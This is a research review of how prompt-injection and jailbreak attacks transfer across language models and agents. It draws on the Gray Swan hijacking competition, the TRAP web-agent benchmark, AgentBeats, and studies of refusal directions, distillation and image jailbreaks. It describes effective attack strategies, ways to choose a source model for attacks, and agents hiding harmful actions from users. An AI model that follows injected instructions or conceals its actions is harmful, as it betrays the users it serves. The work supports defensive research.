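Attacks written in ordinary sentences cross between model families much more often than optimised strings. Most of the evidence comes from a competition in which people attacked models from nine developers, and from an experiment in which researchers tried the same 630 attacks on six models. In both, attacks that worked on the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks often failed to transfer from weak models to strong ones.

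### A competition with 464 attackers

The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with help from several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of their 272,000 attempts succeeded.

The agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, banking or running a smart home in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer by looking at screenshots in 8. In one shopping scenario, the user asks the agent to post a five-star product review. The attacker controls another customer's review, which the agent reads before posting. The attack succeeds if the agent posts a one-star review and tells the user that it posted five stars.

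The competition was harder for attackers than most tests of agents because they also had to deceive the user. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply had concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those cases, for an attack success rate of 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, partly because it concealed the action in only about a quarter of the cases where it took it. An attacker who doesn't mind the user finding out would succeed more often than these rates suggest.

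Attack success rates differed widely between developers. Attacks succeeded no more than 1.3% of the time on any Claude model, and the GPT models also did much better than most. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, score about the same on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The differences probably come from how each developer trained its models. Competitors still broke every model, and their successes on each one grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that they were running out of ways to break even Claude Opus 4.5.

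### What happened when the organisers reran the attacks

To measure transfer, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each once on every model that could handle it. They also added two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without extended reasoning. Each attack stayed in its original scenario, so the rerun tested transfer to new models but not to new requests.

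The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first broken:

| Source model | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% or more | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

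The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model, regardless of developer. Of the 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, at most one worked on Claude Opus 4.5 (the reported rate is 0%, rounded). The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only others to work on Opus more than 10% of the time. This could be because the two models belong to the same family or because Sonnet is also one of the most resistant models.

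About 67 of the attacks (2.5%) worked on Claude Opus 4.5. At least 22 of these had already broken Opus in the competition, so the rate for attacks that came from other models was at most about 1.7%. At the other extreme, 53% of all the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a range of 15–50% for transfer between models in other tests on Gray Swan's platform.

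Attacks that work on a strong model take many more attempts to find. At the competition's rates, one success took about 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who plans to email a stranger's assistant may still prefer to develop the attack on Opus, because an email that works there would have a reasonable chance of working on whatever model the stranger uses.

### Does the pattern reveal a shared flaw?

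Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, whereas attacks on weak models often rely on simpler strategies. The competition's design does not rule out other explanations.

Competitors could switch between models at any time. Someone might develop an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where successes came easily, and then try it on Claude Opus 4.5. If it worked there, the organisers could include it among the Opus attacks, and its success on Gemini in the rerun would look like transfer from the stronger model to the weaker one. The source model in the rerun is therefore a model on which the attack once worked, but it may not be the one the attack was developed on.

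Gemini 3 Pro is a cleaner test because competitors could not practise on it during the competition. About 16% of the attacks in the rerun, roughly 430, worked on it. Of the attacks in the rerun, 344 were originally attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on Gemini 3 Pro, at least 70 of the successes must have come from attacks on other companies' models. Some competitors may have tested those attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro too, but the result is good evidence that attacks transfer to a model that competitors had not tried. The Opus attacks succeeded at least 44% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, far above the average.

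Differences between scenarios may explain some of the imbalance. Competitors broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and those may have been the easiest. The 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL must come from at least 31 scenarios, because the organisers took no more than nine from each. Many of the Qwen attacks were therefore tried on Opus in scenarios where no competitor had broken it. A fairer comparison would use only the scenarios in which competitors had broken both models.

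The sample from Opus is also small, at 44 attacks, so a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger if a few people wrote most of the attacks, which is likely because the 50 most active competitors accounted for about 88% of the activity.

Random variation between runs has the opposite effect, making transfer look weaker than it is. Many attacks that had broken a model in the competition failed when the organisers reran them on that same model. On the Claude and GPT models, these reruns succeeded at least 50% of the time, so an attack that had worked once on Opus might have little better than an even chance of working again. If so, a 60% success rate on another model could mean that the attacks worked about as well there as on Opus.

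The competition also provides little evidence about attackers who have to guess what the user will ask, because competitors could read the conversation before writing their attacks. The rerun used a different model, but the attacks had still been written with that knowledge.

Despite these problems, the finding that one text can work on models from many developers still holds, but the inference that strong models share a more fundamental flaw is less secure. Suppose attacks differ only in strength, models differ only in resistance, and an attack works whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Attacks that broke strong models would then work on weak ones, and most attacks that broke weak models would fail on strong ones. This could happen even if every attack exploited the same tendency to obey instructions found in data. The results suggest strong models have this weakness to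 a lesser degree, but they can be explained without a separate, deeper weakness that only the best attacks can exploit.

### The same attacks on six web agents

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, avoided the problem of attackers moving between models by fixing all their attacks in advance. They built copies of six websites, including Gmail, LinkedIn and Amazon, to test agents that use a browser. The agents had 18 ordinary tasks, such as reading an email or checking a job candidate's profile. For each task, the researchers placed 35 different texts on the page, for a total of 630 attacks.

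Each text combined a principle of human persuasion, such as an appeal to authority or to what other people are doing, with a known technique for manipulating language models. Each also included a button or link, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. This goal was easier than the one in Gray Swan's competition, because the agent only had to click once and nobody checked whether it told the user. The success rate ranged from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1.

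The researchers then measured what share of the attacks that worked on one model also worked on another. For attacks that worked on GPT-5, this share averaged 82.5% across the other five models. For attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, it averaged 39.1%.

Much of this difference is a matter of arithmetic. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that worked on one model and $B$ the set that worked on another. The transfer rates in the two directions are

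$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad T_{B\to A}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}$$

Of the 630 attacks, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. Those 71 attacks are 88.8% of the successes on GPT-5 but only 26.0% of the successes on DeepSeek-R1. Even if all 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 had also worked on DeepSeek-R1, the transfer rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 would have been only about 29%.

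The size of the overlap is more informative than the difference between the two directions. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, an attack that worked on GPT-5 would have only the usual 43% chance of working on DeepSeek-R1, instead of 89%. The table gives the same comparison for each model:

| Model | Success rate over all 630 attacks | Success rate of attacks that worked on GPT-5 | Share of its successes that also worked on GPT-5 |
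|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 78.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81.2% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 88.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 73.8% | 56.7% |

The overlap with GPT-5 was 2 to 4.5 times what chance would produce, and there is no sign of a boundary between families. Attacks that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 were more likely to work on Anthropic's Claude than on GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, even though Claude was more resistant overall.

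Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better when the source model is more robust, so an attacker could develop them on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. But attacks that worked on Llama 4 Maverick transferred 70% of the time on average, about as often as those that worked on Claude. Llama probably avoided many attacks because it was bad at using websites, not because it recognised them. It completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 83% for Claude. A model can therefore look like a good source simply because few attacks work on it.

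The overlap between models may also depend more on how the attacks looked than on what they said. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers alternated between buttons and links, so about half of the attacks probably used buttons. If so, the higher success rate of buttons would by itself raise the share of successful GPT-5 attacks expected to work on DeepSeek-R1 from 43% to about 59%, still well below the 89% they found.

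In a smaller test, the researchers gave three models the same email task and the same 35 texts, once with buttons and once with links. The buttons succeeded between 46% and 66% of the time, and the links between 6% and 9%. The position of the text also mattered. On the copy of LinkedIn, attacks on the three open models succeeded more than half the time when the text was in the "About" section of a profile, but at most 4% of the time when it was in a random post.

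Agents from different developers therefore read web pages in some similar ways. An attacker can exploit these similarities only if she controls the right part of the page, and many real sites would remove a working button that a user added to a comment or profile.

An attacker can also make a text more effective by mentioning the user's task. In a calendar task, the researchers changed up to a fifth of the wording to refer to the event the user had asked about. The average success rate rose from 3% to 19%. It rose on all six models, though on GPT-5 only from one success in 35 to two. In a food delivery task, similar changes raised the average from 7% to 17%, but didn't help on GPT-5, Claude or DeepSeek-R1. Tailoring can thus make a text work on more models, but it also makes the text suitable for fewer tasks.

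### Templates and strategies that work on many tasks

An attacker who can't predict the user's request needs a template that works on many tasks. Dziemian and colleagues looked for such templates among the successful attacks in their competition. They converted each attack into a list of 768 numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning, then linked any two attacks whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (vectors that point in the same direction score 1). They kept the groups of linked attacks that covered at least three scenarios.

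They found five such groups. The largest contained 63 nearly identical attacks that together had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks presented the situation as a simulation and the attacker's instructions as its controls. The other four groups each covered three to eight scenarios and relied on ideas such as invented official rules, or a harmless document that turns into commands partway through.

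The 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of nine models and 21 scenarios. One competitor wrote all 63 attacks, with full knowledge of each scenario, and the researchers don't report how often the same template failed. The results are good evidence that a skilled person can adapt one template to half of the scenarios with small changes, but they don't show that an attacker who doesn't know the scenario could send a single version and expect it to work on any of the nine models.

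Templates that worked this widely were also rare. The five groups contain 117 attacks, equivalent to less than 5% of the 2,679 in the rerun.

Strategies, which attackers reword each time, were much more widespread. The organisers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Text that imitated a model's private reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%. It was among the three most successful strategies on OpenAI's models, on Claude and on the open-weight models. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models often mistake such text for their own reasoning.

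The most successful strategies varied more between kinds of agent than between developers. Only one strategy ranked in the top three in more than one setting (tool use, coding and computer use). This suggests that strategies may transfer more easily between models than between tasks. The rankings are rough, though, because most attempts combined several strategies and the differences in success rate were small.

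The AgentBeats contest tested transfer between tasks more directly by keeping the model the same. Lambda, a cloud computing company, ran it with the University of California, Berkeley, and presented the results at a conference in 2026. Each of 22 teams built an attacking agent and a defending agent, all running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The final round used 21 scenarios the organisers had withheld, and the attacker could revise its text after each failure.

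Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks, which the organisers sorted into ten groups by rhetorical approach. Four of the groups each worked in several scenarios, 14 in total, and contained 46% of the winning attacks. For example, claiming that someone had already approved a request worked both on an agent that checks expenses and on one that reorders industrial supplies. Each of the other six groups was concentrated in a single scenario.

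The 46% is much higher than the 5% in Gray Swan's competition mainly because Lambda grouped attacks that made the same kind of argument, while Dziemian and colleagues grouped attacks with nearly the same wording.

Two teams' results illustrate the value of a general strategy. One team's attacker identified the type of scenario and chose a text specialised for it. That team fell at least 13 places when the contest moved from public scenarios to ones the organisers had kept back. Another team, whose attacker chose from a collection of general approaches, rose at least 13 places. Two teams are too few to prove much, but we would expect this result if specialised attacks overfit to familiar tasks.

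A particular text can be unreliable even when its strategy works widely. Lambda reports that about 9% of the winning attacks in AgentBeats had a nearly identical counterpart that failed, sometimes because of a single word. Chance may explain some of these pairs better than wording does, since identical texts in Gray Swan's rerun also worked one time and failed another. Either way, an attacker with only one attempt can't count on a text that has worked before.

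Lambda also reports that the same approaches dominated in an early test on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It doesn't give each approach's success rate on these models, so the contest is still much better evidence about transfer between tasks than between model families.

### How long a text stays useful

Reused attacks now rarely work on some of the newest models. In Gray Swan's rerun, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), put the rate below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Google's report came out seven months after Dziemian and colleagues described the competition. The drop is smaller for Claude, because only 2.5% of the attacks had worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

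Kurakin and colleagues give no such figure for GPT models, but even GPT-Red's new attacks rarely worked on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the same competition.

A model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable to a few attacks. If Google reran all 2,679 attacks, a rate below 1% means that at most 26 succeeded. Only 44 attacks in that collection came from Claude Opus 4.5, and these transferred best, so in principle more than half of the strongest attacks could still work on such a model. Separate results for those 44 would show more clearly whether the newest models resist them.

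Developers could also learn from the competition, because the organisers gave them the attacks that had worked on their own models and on open-weight ones. A model trained on these might learn to distrust instructions in data, or merely to recognise similar attacks. Testing it on new attacks can help distinguish the two. The swarm that Kurakin and colleagues built still broke Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of its scenarios. It had many tries at each scenario, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the rate for old attacks, but the result shows that a model can resist nearly all of a large collection of proven attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

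An attack text that works on many models may therefore keep working for only months against the newest products, but it can work much longer against a company that stays on an old model. The weights of a downloaded open model don't change, so about half of the attacks in the rerun would probably still work on a copy of Qwen3 VL today, unless its owner has added other defences.

These estimates come from attacks that researchers collected and shared with developers. Someone who keeps an attack secret and uses it sparingly gives developers less chance to train against it, so it may work for longer. Researchers can't easily measure how much longer, because they can test only the attacks they know about.

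## Why some attacks transfer and others do not

An attack built on one model can work on another only if the two models share whatever it exploits. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that what image classifiers share is a reliance on fragile clues. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the right label, including faint patterns that people can't see. The patterns are in the data, so separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones, and an attacker who reverses a pattern to fool one network will often fool the others. In a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f(x)$ is useful but fragile if it agrees with the label on average, yet disagrees once an attacker makes the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

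$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

To test this, the researchers altered photographs slightly until an existing network mislabelled them, then trained new networks on the altered photographs and the wrong labels. In one version, each kind of object always got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". The new network was trained only on pictures that looked mislabelled to a person, yet it classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned this from the faint patterns. The researchers trained five designs of network in this way, and transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most, though this is only a correlation across a small number of designs. Some attacks do not exploit anything that networks share. Preetum Nakkiran deliberately built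 alterations that did not transfer, and found that a network could not learn to classify ordinary images from them.

### Models that represent text in similar ways

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between language models that represent text similarly. It tried the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made from 313 harmful requests and 33 jailbreak strategies, on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much real help it gave with the harmful request. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the mean of its ten scores, and the jailbreak counts as successful if at least one score is 0.5 or higher.

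To compare two models, the researchers gave both of them 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded their activations at the last token of each, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations, known as its nearest neighbours. If $G_A$ is the set of all pairs of an instruction and its neighbour in model A, and $G_B$ is the same for model B, the nearest-neighbour overlap is

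$$\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

If the models shared 50 of each instruction's 100 neighbours, the overlap would be 50/150, or one third. The overlap depends only on which instructions are neighbours, so it can be high even if the two models represent each instruction with quite different numbers.

The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, the researchers calculated the chance that a jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed on the target. A value of 50% would mean that strength on the source did not predict success on the target. No pair with a high overlap had a low value. Some pairs with a low overlap had high values, so similarity may be sufficient for this kind of transfer but isn't necessary. Overlap and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

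These results show whether the same jailbreaks work on both models, but not how many work. If only five jailbreaks succeeded on the target, and they were the five strongest on the source, the overlap would be 100%. The evidence is also correlational. Models with high overlap may often come from the same developer, who could have given them the same safety training.

Angell and colleagues therefore tested whether making models more similar increased transfer. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another model's answers. In three experiments, they trained a student from one model family on the answers that a model from another family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests.

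In all three experiments, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more successful on the model it had imitated. New GCG strings built on the student also transferred better than strings built on the same model before distillation. The largest increase in overlap was from 0.28 to 0.42, or roughly from 44 to 59 shared neighbours in every 100.

This is good causal evidence that imitation increases transfer, because the researchers changed the student's training and measured the effect. It is weaker evidence that the overlap is the reason, because transfer did not closely follow the overlap during training, and the student presumably also learned behaviors that the overlap doesn't measure.

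The result fits the 2023 attack on commercial chatbots, in which strings built on Vicuna, a model trained on conversations with ChatGPT, worked well on GPT-3.5. It also suggests that training a model on a rival's answers makes attacks built on that model work better against the rival's model. This is an inference from three pairs of open models, and Angell and colleagues did not test it on commercial products. If it holds for them, a company could not protect itself by refusing harmful requests, because an attacker could ask its closed model thousands of harmless questions, train an open model on the replies, and build attacks on the open model.

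Weaknesses can also pass in the other direction, from a teacher model to a student model trained on its answers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes experiments with backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that someone plants in a model and later activates with a trigger. Students acquired the backdoor even when they trained on kinds of question that the attacker had not anticipated. But the researchers designed these backdoors to survive distillation, and accidental weaknesses may not pass on so easily.

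Similarity seems to predict transfer less well between model families than within them. *AnchorRep* compares four measures of similarity with the success of transferred GCG strings. On its main measure, the correlation was 0.91 for pairs of models within a family but −0.34 for pairs from different families, so strings transferred between families slightly less often when the models were more similar. The other three measures showed the same reversal. The pattern Angell and colleagues found may therefore come partly from pairs within a family. Their prompts also covered many kinds of jailbreak, so the pattern may instead hold for jailbreaks in general but not for optimised strings.

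*AnchorRep* also tried to reduce transfer by making models less similar. It retrained a Mistral model to represent harmful prompts differently from a model in another family, and the success rate of transferred strings fell from 36% to 1.1%. But the retraining also rewarded activations typical of refusal, and across the five retrained models it usually weakened attacks built directly on the retrained model too. The success rate may therefore have fallen because the Mistral model became harder to attack by any route.

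### Models trained on the same data

If models share weaknesses because they learn from the same data, two models trained on identical data should break on nearly the same jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 models of one billion parameters each. The researchers trained three models separately on each of 25 collections of text, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. Each of the 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

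For every pair of models, the researchers correlated how often each prompt got past one model's refusals with how often it got past the other's. They also took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and measured how often those prompts broke the other. Finally, they took pairs of jailbreak templates in which one beat the other by 10–20 percentage points on one model, and checked how often the order reversed on the other model.

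| What the two models share | Correlation | Success of the best tenth of prompts, relative to the first model | Template leads that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and same training run | 0.984 | 99% | 2% |
| Same data, separate training runs | 0.811 | 93% | 25% |
| Different data | 0.779 | 92% | 27% |

Sharing training data made little difference, though all of the datasets draw heavily on the web and may overlap. Sharing a training run made much more difference. The researchers repeated one run with the same starting values and the same order of data, so only hardware, software and tiny variations in the processors' arithmetic could differ. The repeated run's correlation with the original was 0.84, only slightly higher than for unrelated runs on the same data. Chance during training therefore partly determines which jailbreaks work on a model.

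This was a controlled experiment, so the effects of the data and the run are causal. The automated judge often misclassified refusals as compliance, but the difference between shared and separate runs remained when people labelled answers from four of the models.

The result is evidence that models can share weaknesses without sharing particular data. Models trained on different data still agreed on most prompts, though this may be partly because all 150 models had the same design and had learned to refuse from the same examples.

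To separate general weaknesses from more particular ones, Chang and colleagues also analyzed about 1,200 of the prompts that each combined one of 91 templates with one of 300 harmful requests. They estimated each template's overall strength and how hard each request was to refuse, then removed both effects. The gap in correlation between models that shared a training run and models that did not grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Separate runs thus seem to agree mainly on which templates are strong and which requests are easy, and much less on which combinations work. An attacker who finds a strong template can expect some of its strength to carry over to other models. A weak template that happens to work with one request may be exploiting an accident of that model's training.

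### The refusal direction

None of this explains what a jailbreak does inside a model. Earlier research found that many language models represent refusal largely as a single direction in their activations. To find it, a researcher averages the activations at the last token over harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

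Adding $v$ to a model's activations can make it refuse harmless requests, and removing $v$ can make it comply with harmful ones.

Ball and colleagues measured how GCG suffixes move a model's activations relative to this direction. If $a$ is the activation for a request alone and $a'$ is the activation for the request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

$$\langle a,v\rangle-\langle a',v\rangle$$

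The suffix can also move the activation across the refusal direction. The size of this orthogonal shift is

$$\left\|(a'-a)-\frac{\langle a'-a,\,v\rangle}{\|v\|^{2}}\,v\right\|$$

The researchers tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 harmful requests it was not built for, which gave 990,000 combinations for each of their four small models. Each standard deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. The orthogonal shift mattered less. When the researchers controlled for the push and the request, a larger shift went with more success on two models and less on the other two.

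Similarity in meaning between the requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. A suffix built for a request about hacking is only slightly more likely to work on another hacking request than on one about fraud. This helps explain how a suffix can be universal on one model. The suffix seems to act on the model's tendency to refuse, which many different harmful requests trigger.

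Most of these results concern transfer between requests on one model. In a smaller comparison between models, the push also predicted which suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5. Too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 to show a pattern.

The correlations explain only part of transfer. Unsurprisingly, a suffix that moves a model away from refusal tends to jailbreak it. The measurements don't explain why one suffix would move two different models away from refusal, which is the harder question.

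Ball and colleagues also ran small causal tests. They changed the GCG search to reward a larger push, and the best of six versions raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%. Rewarding the push too heavily lowered the rate. In a separate test, rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at best. These effects were small, and the tests did not measure transfer between models.

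Llama 3.2 had better safety training than Qwen, which may be why its suffixes transferred better. A suffix may need a more general effect to overcome stronger training. Attacks on the strongest models also transferred best in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. But Qwen was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so it could simply be an easy target. Trying both sets of suffixes on a third model would help separate these explanations. The nearest-neighbour overlap between the two models can't account for the difference, because it is the same in both directions.

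### Attacks on the input and attacks inside the model

Some attacks fail to transfer because of where the attacker applies them. Gupta and colleagues distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation directly. They illustrate the distinction with two networks that give the same output as each other for every input but represent the input differently.

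The first network turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and multiplies them by weights $w$ to get its output, $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so the outputs are identical:

$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big)=w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)=f(x)$$

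This is true of every input, including one an attacker has altered. If she changes $x$ to $x+\delta$, then $\tilde f(x+\delta)=f(x+\delta)$, so the attack has the same effect on both networks.

Suppose she instead adds $d$ to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot d$, and the second's changes by

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot d=w\cdot(Qd)$$

The two changes are equal for every $d$ only if $Q^{\top}w=w$. This requires the networks' representations to line up geometrically, which computing the same function doesn't guarantee.

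If $Q$ is a random rotation, the attack will almost certainly have little effect on the second network. The most effective change of a given size to the first network points in the direction of $w$. The ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^{2}}=\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. The ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack would push the second network's output the wrong way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, and the chance that it reaches some level $t$ are

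$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},\qquad \Pr\big(|R|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-(H-1)t^{2}/2}$$

Many models with seven or eight billion parameters have $H=4096$. The average size is then $\sqrt{2/(4096\pi)}\approx 0.0125$, so about 1.2% of the effect would carry over. The chance that 10% or more would carry over is at most $2e^{-20.5}$, which is under 3 in a billion.

Real models don't compute identical functions, and they differ by more than a rotation. But Chang and colleagues found something close to this case when they compared refusal directions in models trained separately on the same data. The directions were almost perpendicular, and removing one model's direction from another model had almost no effect on refusal. After the researchers rotated the direction to fit the second model's activations, removing it had on average 90% of the effect of removing the second model's own direction.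 This is causal evidence that separately trained models can have similar mechanisms for refusal in different internal coordinates. Because each model converts text into its own coordinates, the same text could push both models away from refusal even though their refusal directions are almost perpendicular.

Gupta and colleagues isolated the effect of where an attack is applied by testing ten image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels that made one classifier choose a particular wrong label worked almost as well on the others. Changes to the internal layers usually did not transfer, although changes to an early layer sometimes did.

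Their soft prompts, which replace words with numbers fed directly into the model, also fit the theory. They rarely transferred between independently developed language models, but did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned in different ways. The average cosine similarity between these versions' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

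### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

The theory was meant to explain a puzzle about vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to build images that would make such models comply with harmful requests, working with more than 40 open models. Every image worked on the model it was built on but had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same vision component or language model. An image built against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group. This was surprising because text jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers had both transferred.

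The exceptions, where attacks did transfer, involved nearly identical models. Some new models were trained from the same starting components as an original model, on the same data plus some extra. Images built on the original raised the new models' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. An image built after one pass through the data had almost no effect on the same model after three passes. Images built on eight models closely related to a target transferred to it very well, unless the target's training had followed a different sequence of stages.

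Gupta and colleagues attribute these failures to how the models handle images. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. Each model learns its own conversion, so an adversarial image, much like a soft prompt, reaches the language model as a set of numbers suited to one model's internal coordinates.

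The researchers compared the models' representations of images just after the connecting network and found that no two models had similar ones. They also built text jailbreaks on pairs of these models and tried them on 14 others. The jailbreaks transferred, though success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. When the researchers optimised the connecting network's output directly, which removed the network's influence, those attacks transferred too. These experiments are good evidence that the connecting network blocks transfer. This could not have been predicted from the mathematical argument alone, because an image is an input, and the argument implies that attacks on the input can transfer.

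The explanation also fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose altered pictures for screen-reading agents transferred only between models descended from Qwen2-VL. It can't be complete, though, because Cui, Li and colleagues have since built image jailbreaks that do transfer between models (*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

### Why plain language crosses more easily than optimised strings

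Both kinds of text are attacks on the input, so the mathematical argument allows both to transfer. But the argument assumes that the two models respond identically to every input, and real models probably respond most alike to the kind of text they were all trained on. A plain-language attack is text of this kind, since models from every developer are trained on many messages from managers, official notices and lists of steps, and learn how people usually respond to them.

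An unreadable string is unlike almost anything in the training data, so training did little to make different models respond to it in the same way. The search also selects strings for their effect on the source model, whether they exploit a weakness that other models share or a quirk of that model's training. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the 2023 finding that strings began to transfer less well when the search ran for too long. A direct test would compare readable and unreadable triggers that work equally well on the source model. If the readable ones still transferred better to other model families, the difference couldn't be due to their strength on the source model.

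The success of plain-language attacks can also depend on chance in training. Chang and colleagues' experiment used jailbreak templates written by people, yet a quarter of the 10–20 point leads reversed between separate training runs on the same data. Readability probably makes transfer more likely but does not guarantee it.

### How far the explanations apply to agents

Most of this evidence comes from jailbreaks of small open models. The refusal direction may matter little when an agent encounters a hidden instruction to mark an email as read, because the model never learned to refuse such a request. The agent's mistake is to treat the instruction as the user's, and its activations might represent that mistake in some other way.

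*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports evidence of such a direction. On AgentDojo's simulated tasks, the researchers compared an agent's activations when an injected instruction hijacked it with its activations when it resisted. Shifting the activations along the resulting direction reduced the attack success rate from 34.6% to 21.2% on team chat tasks and from 31.2% to 18.8% on office tasks, while a random direction had almost no effect on the chat tasks. The direction kept 70–75% of its effect on kinds of attack not used to estimate it. This is causal evidence that different injections act partly through the same mechanism within a model, which could help explain why some are universal. It doesn't show that other models have the same mechanism.

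*Hidden in Memory* (2026) compares several models using attacks that plant false information in an agent's stored memory. The researchers trained probes to recognise the attacks from one model's activations, then applied the probes to other models. After the researchers rotated one model's activations to match the other's, the probes ranked an attack above a harmless example between 74% and 85% of the time for almost all pairs of models, compared with 50% for guessing. Another method of matching the activations failed, so the result depends on finding the right rotation.

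The models therefore seem to represent these attacks in partly similar ways, but the evidence is correlational. Two models could both represent a text as an attack while only one follows it. Hofer and colleagues think attacks built on Qwen and Gemma agents fail on GPT-5 partly because of its size and safety training and partly because it tends to continue the user's task. A model could have all of these advantages and still represent text much as Qwen does.

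## What transfer changes when an agent uses several models

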